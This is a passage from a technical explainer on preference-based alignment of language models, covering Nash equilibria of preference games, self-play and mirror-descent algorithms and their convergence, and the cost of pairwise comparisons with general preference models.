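π_β(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y; mixture)/τ)

Raising both sides to the power 1 − β and multiplying by π_ref(y)^β turns the left side into the mixture:

mixture(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp((1 − β) r(y; mixture)/τ)

This is the equilibrium equation with τ replaced by τ/(1 − β), so the mixture is the equilibrium of a game with a stronger penalty, as Calandriello and colleagues observe. With β = 0.5, the penalty doubles. The trained policy π_β is the best reply to this more strongly penalized mixture.

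The next table compares the options in the cycle, with τ = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives brief, medium and long answers 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. Its last column shows how often the strongest single answer, here the long one, beats the resulting policy. Figures are rounded.

| Opponents | Brief | Medium | Long | Best win rate against the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy (β = 1) | 56% | 17% | 27% | 56% |
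| Equal mixture (β = 0.5) | 50% | 20% | 31% | 55% |
| Current policy (β = 0) | 46% | 24% | 30% | 54% |

The resulting policy is harder to beat when the opponents are closer to the current policy, although the differences are small at this τ. Zhang and colleagues measure how easily a policy π can be beaten with the duality gap, which is the best score any policy can get against π minus the worst score π can get against any policy. Without a KL penalty, the gap equals twice the highest reward, minus 1, and it is zero only at an equilibrium. Finding the highest reward for a language model would require searching every possible text, so in practice a developer can only look for a response or a rival model that does well against π.

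In experiments, the mixture sometimes did better than theory would suggest. Munos and colleagues trained models to summarize text and used Google's PaLM 2 as the judge. The mixture model with β = 0.125 beat the self-play model 59% of the time and the model trained against the reference 84% of the time. But training probably left the models some way from the policies it was meant to produce. The model trained to beat the reference did so 94% of the time, compared with 98% for the self-play model. A likely reason is that once nearly every response beats the reference, the win rates are all close to 1 and no longer separate good responses from better ones.

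The researchers also used the same settings for all their preference-based methods. When Calandriello and colleagues instead tuned each method separately on a summarization task, IPO with opponents from the current policy won 51.5% of comparisons against IPO with opponents from a mixture, a difference within the variation between runs. Mixing also complicates sampling, because language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and can't sample directly from the mixture over whole responses. Both groups therefore mixed the two models' probabilities at each token, which gives a somewhat different distribution.

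All these options assume that the preference function is correct. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) considers an opponent that can also exploit errors in that function. At the ordinary equilibrium, the policy is its own best reply, so a mixture of the policy and the reference approximates the strongest opponent well. When the preferences can shift, the best reply is a different policy, so the method trains a second model as the opponent.

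## Training algorithms and whether they converge

The equilibrium condition lets a developer recognize the right policy but doesn't provide a method for finding it. The obvious method is to train the model against itself in small steps. Each step, if computed exactly, produces a policy that beats the previous one, but when preferences are cyclic, the policies can circle the equilibrium and drift away from it. Their average does approach the equilibrium, but deploying an average of thousands of language models is impractical, so much of the research on these algorithms is about making the latest policy converge too.

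### The self-play update

At step t, the algorithm computes the reward r(y; π_t) of every response and sets

π_{t+1}(y) = π_t(y) · exp(r(y; π_t)/η) / Z_t

where Z_t makes the probabilities add up to one. Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published this type of rule in 1997 under the name Hedge. Swamy and colleagues apply it to preferences in an algorithm they call self-play preference optimization (SPO).

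The new policy is the exact maximizer of

P(π ≻ π_t) − η · KL(π ‖ π_t)

With the opponents fixed at π_t, the first term is the average of r(y; π_t) under π. The expression is therefore the standard training objective with π_t in place of the reference policy and η in place of τ, so the solution derived earlier still applies. Unlike the penalty with strength τ, the penalty with strength η limits only how far the policy can move in a single step.

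The size of the improvement follows from the update. Taking logarithms gives log(π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)) = r(y; π_t)/η − log Z_t. Multiply both sides by π_{t+1}(y) − π_t(y) and add up over all responses. The constant log Z_t drops out, and the average reward under π_t is 1/2, so

P(π_{t+1} ≻ π_t) = 1/2 + η · [KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t) + KL(π_t ‖ π_{t+1})]

Both divergences are positive unless the policy has stopped changing, so until then each exact update produces a policy that beats the previous one. Rosset and colleagues claim this kind of monotonic improvement for Direct Nash Optimization, their practical approximation of the update.

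### Six winning steps that end in a loss

In the cycle with two-thirds majorities, suppose a model gives brief, medium and long answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Their rewards are then 0.517, 0.450 and 0.533. With η = 0.1, one step multiplies the three probabilities by about 1.12, 0.58 and 1.33. The table continues for five more steps. Its distance column is KL(π* ‖ π_t), where π* is the equilibrium that gives each length of answer a third of the time.

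| Step | Brief | Medium | Long | Distance from equilibrium | Win rate against previous policy | Win rate against starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0.070 | | |
| 1 | 56% | 17% | 27% | 0.121 | 51.0% | 51.0% |
| 2 | 44% | 10% | 46% | 0.211 | 51.8% | 51.8% |
| 3 | 21% | 9% | 71% | 0.360 | 52.8% | 52.3% |
| 4 | 6% | 18% | 76% | 0.487 | 52.3% | 51.8% |
| 5 | 2% | 46% | 52% | 0.683 | 54.2% | 49.5% |
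| 6 | 1% | 80% | 19% | 0.965 | 55.3% | 46.7% |

Each policy beats its predecessor, and the margins tend to grow, but the sixth policy loses to the one that training started from. This is possible because pairwise preferences between policies need not be transitive. A developer who compared each new checkpoint only with the last would see steady progress and miss the loss to the starting policy.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, progress accumulates because the order of the rewards never changes and every update shifts probability towards higher-scored responses. Any later policy therefore wins at least half of its comparisons with any earlier one.

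The growing distance in the table is no accident of the starting point or the step size. If an equilibrium gives every response some probability, all rewards against it equal 1/2, so every policy ties with it. Putting the update into the definition of KL divergence then gives

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) − KL(π* ‖ π_t) = log Σ π_t(y) · exp((r(y; π_t) − 1/2)/η)

The exponents average zero under π_t. Because the exponential function is convex, the π_t-weighted sum of the exponentials is at least 1, and it equals 1 only if all the rewards are equal. Each update therefore moves the policy away from such an equilibrium unless the policy is already at one. A larger η slows this drift but does not stop it.

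If there is a Condorcet winning response and no ties, the latest policy converges once the steps are small enough. That response beats π_t more than half the time, which adds a negative term to the right-hand side, and at that point this term outweighs the other.

### Why one player is enough and the average converges

Swamy and colleagues show that a preference game can be solved by training a single policy, instead of the usual two trained against each other. Suppose both players start from the same policy and follow the same deterministic rule. Since P(y ≻ y') + P(y' ≻ y) = 1, a response gets the same reward whichever player gives it. By induction, the two policies remain identical after every step, so the developer can drop one of them. This halves the memory and avoids the instability of training two models against each other. Swamy and colleagues extend the argument to randomized rules.

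The average converges because of a property called no regret. A learner's regret is the amount by which the best single response, chosen in hindsight, would have outperformed it over the whole run. A no-regret algorithm keeps this total growing more slowly than the number of steps T. To see why the self-play update qualifies, subtract 1/2 from every reward, which leaves the update unchanged, and write Z'_t for the new normalizing sum. Adding up the logarithms of the updates over T steps gives, for any response y,

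log(π_{T+1}(y)/π₁(y)) = Σ (r(y; π_t) − 1/2)/η − Σ log Z'_t

The left side is at most log(1/π₁(y)), because no probability exceeds 1. An inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding limits each log Z'_t to 1/(8η²). Rearranging and dividing by T yields

average over t of r(y; π_t) ≤ 1/2 + η · log(1/π₁(y))/T + 1/(8η)

The reward is linear in the policy, so the left side is the reward of y against the even mixture of all T policies, written π̄. If the first policy is uniform over n responses and the developer sets η = √(T/(8 ln n)), the bound becomes

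r(y; π̄) ≤ 1/2 + √(ln n/(2T))

For three responses, nothing beats the mixture more than 57.4% of the time after 100 steps, or 50.7% after 10,000. ∎

A language model starts from a trained policy, so log(1/π₁(y)) replaces ln n. If the starting model gives a response once in a million samples, the algorithm needs about 2,800 steps to guarantee that this response beats the mixture no more than 55% of the time. When one policy clearly beats all others, Swamy and colleagues prove that the error shrinks faster, roughly as 1/T.

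At η = 0.1 the term 1/(8η) is 1.25, so the bound guarantees nothing for the steps in the table. Averaging the policies still helps. An even mixture of the seven policies gives the three answers 26%, 30% and 44% of the time. No answer beats this mixture more than 53.1% of the time, while the brief answer beats the seventh policy alone 60.2% of the time.

Swamy and colleagues saw the same circling in a simulated four-legged robot. Their preference function compared the robot's final positions on a plane. Each direction lost to the next one around the circle, and among positions in the same direction, the one farther from the center won. During training, the robot's final positions swept around a full circle. Only the average of the policies resembled the equilibrium, which spreads evenly over all directions.

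### The trouble with deploying an average

To answer a prompt with the averaged policy, a server would pick one of the T models at random and use it to generate a response. Each response takes no more computation than usual, but the server has to keep every model available. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a thousand of them take up about 14 terabytes.

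Averaging the parameters instead gives a single model, but its output distribution only approximates the mixture. Munos and colleagues tried this in their summarization experiment, using a moving average of past parameters as the opponent. The averaged model beat the latest one 66% of the time with the slower of two averaging rates and 48% with the faster one. The practical version of SPO does no averaging and returns whichever policy did best on validation data.

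Averaging policies takes little computation when the policy is a small table. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) leaves the language model unchanged and draws N responses from it for each prompt. A preference model compares every pair, and a self-play algorithm finds an approximate equilibrium among the N candidates. The average of all the algorithm's policies is a list of N numbers. On three datasets the method did much better than the unmodified model, and on summarization it matched the win rate of a fine-tuned model.

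The theoretical guarantee is harder to use. It limits the duality gap to five times the preference model's error multiplied by a coverage constant, and it requires the number of samples to exceed that constant. Hosseini and colleagues define the constant as one divided by the probability of the model's rarest possible response, which makes the constant extremely large for free text.

For ordinary training, researchers therefore want last-iterate convergence, which means that the final policy itself approaches the equilibrium.

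### Mixing in the reference policy

A KL penalty helps because it pulls the policy inward while the self-play update pushes it around the circle. Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, uses this pull twice. (MD stands for mirror descent, the family of methods to which the self-play update belongs.) At each step it forms the mixture

m_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−τ/η) · π_ref(y)^(τ/η)

and then applies the self-play update to it:

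π_{t+1}(y) ∝ m_t(y) · exp(r(y; m_t)/η)

The step starts from the mixture m_t and also draws the opposing responses from it. Ordinary mirror descent on the penalized game also starts from m_t, but it draws the opposing responses from π_t.

The difference can determine whether training converges. Suppose the cycle has a uniform reference policy, τ = 0.05, η = 0.1 and the same starting policy as before, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2). Under Nash-MD, the distance from equilibrium falls from 0.070 to 0.033, 0.015 and 0.008 in three steps. Under ordinary mirror descent, it goes to 0.069, 0.082 and 0.080, and the policy keeps circling. Raising η above about 0.12, which makes the steps smaller, would let mirror descent converge as well.

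Munos and colleagues prove that every step of Nash-MD satisfies

KL(π*_τ ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − τ/η) · KL(π*_τ ‖ π_t) + 2/η²

where π*_τ is the equilibrium of the penalized game. The first term shrinks the existing distance and the second allows for overshooting. With a constant η, the bound levels off at 2/(τη). If η instead grows over time as τ(t + 2)/2, the distance after T steps is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). For τ = 0.1, this guarantees a distance below 0.01 after about 80,000 steps.

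The proof assumes exact rewards and a separate probability for every response. Munos and colleagues note that ordinary mirror descent also has a last-iterate guarantee, but its convergence rate depends on the smallest probability that the reference policy gives to any response. The Nash-MD bound does not depend on this probability, which matters for language models because most texts are extremely improbable.

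Mixing with a fixed weight β changes the target of training, as the comparison of opponents showed. Nash-MD avoids this because its weight, τ/η, shrinks as the training steps get smaller, so the policy approaches the equilibrium of the intended game.

Convergence is also easier when preferences are nearly transitive. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) considers how well a sum f(y) + g(y') can approximate (P(y ≻ y') − 1/2)/τ over all pairs. If the fit is perfect, the best reply is the same against every opponent, and a single unrestrained step reaches the equilibrium. Otherwise, the largest error in the best fit determines how fast a suitably tuned mirror descent converges. Tuning it requires knowing that error, which is hard to compute for a large set of responses.

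When the error is small, repeatedly taking the best reply under the KL penalty achieves most of its effect in two rounds. The first round amounts to standard training with win rates against the reference policy as the reward. The second adds the main correction for non-transitivity, and later rounds change little. But the error involves dividing by τ, so a weak penalty magnifies even mild cycles. In the two-thirds cycle with τ = 0.1, the error is about 1.7, which is too large to stop after two rounds.

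### Looking one step ahead

The self-play update cycles because it computes rewards against the current policy, which the update then changes. An extragradient method takes a trial step, computes rewards against the trial policy, and then uses those rewards to update the original policy.

In the cycle, the trial step moves the policy from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.56, 0.17, 0.27), as in the table. Against that policy, the three answers have rewards of 0.485, 0.451 and 0.565. Updating the original policy with these rewards gives about (0.43, 0.18, 0.38). The distance from equilibrium falls from 0.070 to 0.064, whereas the trial step alone raises it to 0.121. This update uses no KL penalty.

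Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, combine this look-ahead with a pull towards the reference policy. Both the trial step and the real step start from the mixture m_t. With exact rewards, they prove that

KL(π*_τ ‖ π_T) ≤ (1 − τ/η)^T · KL(π*_τ ‖ π₀)

so the distance shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. Optimization researchers call this linear convergence, and it is much faster in the long run than Nash-MD's 1/T. By choosing a very small τ, EGPO can also approach an equilibrium of the game without a penalty, in a number of steps roughly proportional to one over the desired duality gap.

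The theorem requires η to be at least τ + 2n + 1, where n is the number of possible responses. With τ = 0.1, the guaranteed distance halves about every 49 steps for three responses and about every 14 million steps for a million responses. Developers use far larger step sizes, which the theorem does not cover.

Zhou and colleagues also trained a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, using another fine-tuned copy as the judge. EGPO's best checkpoint beat the reference policy 77% of the time, compared with 73% for both Nash-MD and mirror descent. EGPO's two best checkpoints won 53% to 56% of direct comparisons with Nash-MD's.

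Magnetic preference optimization, another method in the test, did slightly worse than Nash-MD against the reference policy but beat Nash-MD 51% to 54% of the time head to head. Both methods beat the reference policy, so there is no cycle among the three, although Zhou and colleagues describe the judge's preferences as non-transitive on this evidence. The result does show that win rates against one fixed opponent can rank two trained models differently from a direct comparison.

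EGPO needs two sets of rewards for each step. Optimistic methods need only one, because they form each trial policy using the rewards from the previous trial policy as a forecast. They then measure new rewards against the current trial policy and use them for both the real step and the next forecast.

The best-known example is optimistic multiplicative weights update. According to *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (2026), Constantinos Daskalakis and Ioannis Panageas proved in 2019 that its latest policy converges in two-player zero-sum games, and Chen-Yu Wei and colleagues later showed that the convergence is linear. Wei's proof assumes a unique equilibrium.

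Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback*, drop that assumption for preference games. They prove linear convergence to an equilibrium of the game without a KL penalty, after an initial phase in which the policy may still oscillate. The step size must satisfy η > 2L, where L is the largest amount by which any majority exceeds one-half. In the two-thirds cycle, η must exceed 1/3.

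The length of the initial phase depends on ε, the smallest probability in the equilibrium that the algorithm approaches. Wei's bound contains the factor exp(4 ln(n)/ε), which has about 800 digits for 100 equally likely responses. Chen and colleagues' bound grows only as a power of 1/ε. Its leading factor, 1/ε⁶, is still a trillion in that example, but they think the true time is shorter.

A more serious limitation is that there must be an equilibrium that gives every response a positive probability. This holds in the two-thirds cycle, but it fails whenever one response is a Condorcet winner and there are no ties, because the only equilibrium then gives that response all the probability. It also fails if the set contains a nonsensical answer that loses to all the others. Real sets usually contain such answers. In simulations with 10 responses, the algorithm converged linearly, while methods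 with a KL penalty stalled at an error determined by the penalty. Chen and colleagues did not have the resources to test the algorithm on a language model.

### Learning from sampled comparisons

Most of these rates assume exact rewards, but a developer has only a limited number of noisy comparisons. Zhou and colleagues prove that EGPO still converges at the same rate under random errors, but only to within a distance proportional to the variance of those errors. Using more comparisons per step reduces the remaining error, while running more steps does not.

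With noisy feedback, the latest policy can also converge more slowly than the average policy, even with the best possible algorithm. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) reports that when a player sees only the outcome of each round, the best possible error after t rounds is of order t^(−1/2) for the average policy. For the latest policy, the best rate that holds with high probability is t^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, reaching an error of 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds for the average policy and 100 million for the latest.

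The same work proves that the gap closes if the player also sees the opponent's action. Preference training meets this condition, since the developer has both responses in every comparison. *Minimax Last-Iterate Convergence in Matrix Games with Observed Actions* (2026) explicitly connects this setting to preference learning and achieves the best possible dependence on the numbers of responses and rounds, up to logarithmic factors.

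### What breaks with a neural network

A self-play step multiplies the probability of each response by its own factor. A language model doesn't store a separate probability for each response, so changing its parameters to make one response more likely also changes the probabilities of many others.

Many methods therefore treat each step as a separate small training problem, an inner loop in which the network is trained to match the policy given by the formula. In practice, developers can run only a few gradient steps on each problem, and the errors carry over to the next. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, the three methods with an inner loop failed to converge with ten inner steps, even though they took three to ten times as long to run as the others.

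Zhou and colleagues remove the inner loop by showing that each half of an EGPO step equals one gradient step on a version of the IPO loss. The equivalence requires pairs of responses drawn uniformly from all possible responses, and nearly all possible text responses are gibberish. They approximate uniform sampling by sampling from the current model with extra randomness, restricted to the ten most likely tokens at each position.

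Even without an inner loop, the theory for tabular policies does not carry over to neural networks, because the objective is no longer concave in the parameters being trained. In *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) study the simplest neural version of self-play. This method samples two responses from the current policy and shifts probability towards the winner, with a correction for the KL penalty. They prove that the latest policy converges under several technical conditions, including that the penalty is strong enough relative to how sharply the policy changes with its parameters.

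The proof requires this condition because the best reply changes whenever the policy does, and a strong penalty limits how fast it changes. Tiapkin and colleagues do not know whether the condition is necessary for convergence, but in their experiments with weak penalties, the distance from equilibrium rose and fell during training.

Raising τ would stabilize training but change the equilibrium. The solution is to add a second, temporary penalty for moving away from a recent copy of the policy. Each stage of training approximately solves the game with both penalties, and the resulting policy becomes the copy for the next stage. As the policy settles, the difference between it and the copy disappears, and so does the second penalty, so the target is still the equilibrium for the original τ.

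With a single prompt and a separate parameter for each response, the number of comparisons needed for an error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε². For many prompts and a broader class of parameterized policies, the guaranteed bound grows as 1/ε⁴, and some additional error remains from the network's limits. These policies must also satisfy regularity conditions that nobody has verified for large language models.

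The practical version, Nash Prox, replaces the stages with a copy of the model whose parameters are a moving average of the model's own. In a synthetic game with randomly generated prompts, it came closer to equilibrium than Nash-MD, EGPO and the other methods tested. EGPO's look-ahead was not enough to stabilize training in this game.

Tiapkin and colleagues then trained a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion parameters and had a larger Gemma model judge the results. Nash Prox beat online IPO, which lacks the second penalty, 56% of the time, and beat DPO trained on fresh samples from the model 53% of the time. That version of DPO does not aim for the equilibrium and diverged in the synthetic game, but it beat online IPO 53% of the time. In this test, a method that aims for the equilibrium beat DPO only when it included the second penalty, which stabilizes training.

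## What the pairwise comparisons cost and how to need fewer

The self-play update and its variants all use the rewards r(y; π), which developers have to estimate by comparing responses. Comparing every pair takes many calls to the judge, and the resulting win rates are noisy. Developers can reduce both the number of calls and the noise, but most shortcuts give up some accuracy or some of the ability to represent arbitrary preferences.

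### Counting the calls

A reward model scores K responses to a prompt in K calls. A preference model needs K(K − 1)/2 calls to compare every pair, or twice as many if the developer shows each pair in both orders to correct for position bias.

| Responses (K) | Reward model | Preference model, one order | Preference model, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 16 | 16 | 120 | 240 |
| 64 | 64 | 2,016 | 4,032 |

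A developer can also store a reward model's scores and reuse them throughout training, whereas a win rate against the model's own output goes out of date as soon as the policy changes. The old pairwise judgments are still valid, but their opponents were sampled from the old policy. Weighting each old opponent y' by π_new(y')/π_old(y') corrects for this. The correction works only while the two policies are close, because otherwise a few opponents get almost all the weight.

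### How noisy a win rate is

In the two-thirds cycle, when the model gives brief, medium and long answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the two highest rewards differ by only 1/60, or about 0.017. Suppose a developer estimates each reward from n independent yes/no comparisons. Each comparison has a variance of about 1/4, because both win rates are close to one-half. The difference between the two estimates therefore has a variance of about 1/(2n). For the gap to equal two standard errors,

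1/60 = 2 · √(1/(2n)), so n = 2 · 60² = 7,200

With 7,200 comparisons per response, the two estimates are in the right order about 98% of the time. With 15 comparisons per response, as in a group of 16 responses, they are in the right order only slightly more than half the time.

Using a preference model that outputs probabilities removes the noise of individual verdicts, so the only remaining noise comes from which opponents the developer samples. In the cycle, this reduces the number of comparisons needed to 500 per response. This reduction depends on accurate probabilities, since an error of two percentage points would be larger than the gap.

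Comparing both responses with the same opponents can also help, but only if the responses tend to do well against the same ones. In the cycle, the long answer does best against brief answers and the brief answer does best against medium ones, so sharing opponents makes the estimated difference between them slightly noisier.

Sharing helps, for example, when half of the opponents are strong and half are weak, and one response beats the strong ones 10% of the time and the weak ones 92%, while another beats them 8% and 90% of the time. The table shows roughly how many comparisons each response needs for the gap between the two to equal two standard errors.

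| Preferences | Judge's output | Separate opponents | Shared opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds cycle | Yes or no | 7,200 | 7,400 |
| Two-thirds cycle | Probability | 500 | 760 |
| Strong and weak opponents | Yes or no | 5,000 | 1,600 |
| Strong and weak opponents | Probability | 3,400 | 1 |

Training doesn't need this precision at every step. Yu (2026), in *Ordinal Credit Assignment*, proves that if K responces are sampled independently from the policy, the share of the other responses that each one beats equals, on average, its true win rate. The expected update is then the gradient of the win rate against a frozen copy of the current policy. With small updates, errors from different prompts and steps largely cancel. The proof does not cover GRPO's usual division by the group's standard deviation, which is itself noisy.

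Some kinds of judge error do more damage than others. If a judge reverses a quarter of its verdicts at random, the expected signal halves. If the errors fall mainly on close pairs, clear comparisons keep almost their full weight. A bias towards the first response adds noise but does not change the expected update, provided the order of presentation doesn't depend on the responses. In Yu's experiments, mostly on simulated control tasks, a 25% error rate made training collapse when the reversals were random, but barely affected it when the errors fell on close pairs or came from position bias.

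### One vector per response

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, a different team from the one behind *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, avoid most of the calls. Their General Preference Model (GPM) reads each response once, together with the prompt, and outputs a vector v of 2k numbers arranged in k pairs (a₁, b₁), …, (a_k, b_k). The score of y over y' is

s(y, y') = Σ λ_l · (a_l b'_l − b_l a'_l)

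where the sum runs over the k pairs, and the weights λ_l are at least zero and depend only on the prompt. The predicted preference is P(y ≻ y') = σ(s(y, y')), so the score is the log-odds. Swapping the responses reverses the sign of the score, a property called skew-symmetry, so the two probabilities always sum to 1 and the model has no position bias.

K responses need only K passes through the network. Each pair's score then takes a few multiplications, which is very little computation by comparison.

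Two numbers per response are enough to represent the cycle of two-thirds majorities. Zhang and colleagues scale each vector to length 1, so with k = 1 every response is a point on a circle at an angle θ. The score is then λ · sin(θ' − θ). If the brief, medium and long answers sit at 0°, 120° and 240°, each beats the next with a score of 0.866λ. Setting λ = 0.8 makes this score ln 2, which makes every majority two-thirds.

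With enough numbers per response, the same formula fits any table of finite log-odds. Let S be such a table for n responses, with S(j, i) = −S(i, j), and use n pairs with every λ equal to 1. Let a_i be the list with a 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere, and let b_i be half of column i of S. Then

s(i, j) = a_i · b_j − b_i · a_j = S(i, j)/2 − S(j, i)/2 = S(i, j) ∎

This construction uses 2n numbers per response, and Zhang and colleagues show that n are enough when n is even. The vectors in the proof have different lengths, but adding one more pair (c_i, 0) to each can make the lengths equal without changing any score. Rescaling every λ then allows vectors of length 1.

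In practice the vectors had only two to eight numbers, which limits what they can represent. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* shows that two numbers cannot represent both a cycle and a response that beats all of its members. Two numbers place each response on a circle, where it beats only those in the half-circle ahead of it, and the members of a cycle never all fit in one half-circle. Four numbers are enough, with one pair for the cycle and the other for the winner.

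The same work argues that for any fixed vector size, some cycle makes such a winner impossible. However, its proof fixes the cycle's vectors in advance. If the vectors can change, the four-number construction fits the cycle used in the proof.

Its remedy is a hybrid model that adds an ordinary reward to the GPM score, so the log-odds become r(y) − r(y') + s(y, y'). A response with a large enough reward then ranks above every response in a cycle. The hybrid model needs one extra number per response.

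Theorists also assume the limit on vector size. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) assumes that true preferences come from a low-rank skew-symmetric matrix, which has far fewer unknowns to learn from comparisons than a full preference table.

Another drawback of processing responses separately is that the network cannot check a claim in one against the other, as a preference model can when it processes both together.

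### Averaging the scores

The GPM score is linear in the opponent's vector, so its average over opponents drawn from the policy is

Σ π(y') · s(y, y') = s(y, m), where m = Σ π(y') · v(y')

The mean vector m therefore replaces the whole set of opponents. A developer averages the vectors of K sampled responses and then computes one product for each response. When the policy changes, the response vectors are still valid and only m needs updating.

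Zhang and colleagues use this average in General Preference Optimization (GPO). At each step, GPO trains the new policy so that log(π_{t+1}(y)/π_t(y)) is close to s(y, m)/η. This is the self-play update with averaged scores in place of win rates.

Average score and win rate can rank responses differently because the logistic function is not linear. Suppose one response beats half of its opponents 99% of the time and the other half 40% of the time. Its average score is 2.1 and its win rate is 69.5%. A second response beats every opponent 80% of the time, so it has a higher win rate but an average score of only 1.4. The first response has the higher average score because averaging scores gives more weight to lopsided wins.

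Averaging the scores also changes the equilibrium. In the earlier cycle with majorities of 90%, 60% and 60%, the win-rate equilibrium gives the three responses probabilities of 17%, 17% and 67%. With averaged scores, these become 13%, 13% and 73%, and y₂ beats the resulting policy 51.9% of the time. The difference is small here, but averaging removes the guarantee that no response beats the policy more than half the time.

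Averaged scores have the advantage of agreeing with standard training when the Bradley-Terry model is exact. The average score is then the ordinary reward minus a constant, so in the example where 90% of judges prefer A, the policy with τ = 1 outputs A 90% of the time rather than 60%.

A developer who wants win rates can still get them from K network passes by applying the logistic function to each pair's score before averaging. This extra arithmetic takes little compute, so the choice between win rates and average scores depends mainly on what the developer wants to optimize.

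The mean vector also shows whether the "cyclic" part of the hybrid model is really cyclic. If m is zero, that part adds nothing to any response's average score. In one trained model, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* found a mean of about (0.13, −0.51), so the "cyclic" part also helped rank responses from better to worse.

### Results with the General Preference Model

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested GPM using models with 2 and 8 billion parameters. The first test used preference cycles built from UltraFeedback's ratings of separate qualities. GPM predicted every preference correctly on all four datasets, while a Bradley-Terry reward model got 50% to 63% right.

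No single ranking can match more than two of the three preferences in a cycle of three, so the better Bradley-Terry results were close to the 67% maximum. The datasets were small, with 216 to 363 instances each, and the test pairs came from the same data as the training pairs. The result confirms that GPM can learn cycles but doesn't show that it generalizes to new ones.

On RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs with a known better answer, the best GPM scored 82.3% with the smaller model, compared with 74.9% for Bradley-Terry. With the larger model, the scores were 91.9% and 90.6%. Cycles cannot explain these gains, because RewardBench has only one pair per prompt and so contains no cycles.

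The advantage largely disappeared on RewardBench 2, a later benchmark in which a model mostly has to pick the best of four responses. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, GPM and Bradley-Terry tied at 70.1% with the 8-billion-parameter model. With the smaller model, GPM scored 55.3% or 56.4%, depending on the size of its vectors, and Bradley-Terry scored 55.9%. The hybrid model did slightly better than both, scoring 71.0% at the larger size and 57.6% at the smaller.

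Training language models on GPM scores gave mixed results. The next table shows how Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored on AlpacaEval 2.0 after three rounds of GPO, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Before training, the model's win rate was 23% with or without adjusting for length.

| Source of scores | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, 2 billion parameters | 44.2% | 42.2% | 2,151 |
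| GPM, 2 billion parameters | 48.3% | 37.7% | 2,582 |
| Bradley-Terry, 8 billion parameters | 38.6% | 40.4% | 1,969 |
| GPM, 8 billion parameters | 41.5% | 39.0% | 3,249 |

GPM raised the ordinary win rate at both sizes but lowered the length-controlled win rate, which adjusts for judges' preference for long answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPM may score comprehensive answers higher. The figures are equally consistent with GPM having learned a bias towards length that training then exploited.

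Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) got much better results in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* by using GPM for online reinforcement learning. Their method samples eight responses per prompt and computes each response's average score against the other seven, separately for each of k = 3 pairs of numbers. It divides each of the three averages by its standard deviation within the group, then sums them using the weights λ. If one pair begins to account for most of the variation between responses, a controller reduces that pair's weight and strengthens the KL penalty.

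The method reached a length-controlled win rate of 56.5%, compared with 41.9% for GRPO starting from the same Llama model and using a Bradley-Terry reward model of the same size. The method's answers averaged only 1,600 tokens. With k = 1, its win rate was 44.2%. Normalizing the three averages together lowered the win rate by about 4 points, and removing the controller lowered it by 3.7.

These gains are weak evidence that cycles matter. A single pair of numbers can already represent a simple cycle, though not one with another response that beats every response in it. Umer and colleagues credit the improvement to preventing any one quality, such as length, from dominating the reward. They also tested only one base model and one source of preference data.

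The method is also no longer guaranteed to converge to the equilibrium. As in GRPO, dividing by standard deviations makes the reward nonlinear in the policy, so the earlier convergence results do not apply.

### Win rates within a sampled group

GRPO already samples a group of responses to each prompt, so each response can be compared with others in its group. If a judge compares every pair in a group of G responses, the reward for response i is the fraction of the other G − 1 responses that it beats.

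*Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced this reward for text-to-image models to fix a problem with scoring images one at a time. Similar images get nearly identical scores, and GRPO then divides by a tiny standard deviation, which turns trivial differences into large training signals. In the paper's experiments, one reward model's scores kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark. Win rates greatly reduced such exploitation and improved the overall result on the paper's own benchmark by 5.84%.

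A win rate avoids tiny standard deviations by ignoring how much better one image is than another. If pairwise comparisons of eight images produce a consistent ranking, the win rates are always 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, however much or little the images differ. Part of the benefit may therefore come from using ranks, which GOPO obtained from a single score per response, without pairwise comparisons.

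Yes/no verdicts can also change the target of training. A judge model that always picks the likelier winner turns a 51% preference into a certain one. In the cycle with majorities of 90%, 60% and 60%, all three majorities become 100%, and the equilibrium gives each option a probability of one third. Using the judge's probabilities, or sampling verdicts from them, avoids this.

Language models can use the same reward, and comparisons seem to suit AI judges. Yu found their comparisons to be 7 to 10 percentage points more accurate than their scores for individual outcomes. But the number of calls grows quadratically with the number of outcomes. *ArenaRL* (2026), which trains AI agents on open-ended tasks, describes comparing every pair as too computationally demanding for large groups and uses it mainly as a gold standard for judging schemes that need less computation.

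### Skipping some of the pairs

The simplest way to save calls is to compare each response with a few others chosen at random. Comparing each of 64 responses with six others takes 192 calls instead of 2,016. The win rates are still correct on average, but their standard error from yes/no verdicts rises from about 0.06 to 0.20.

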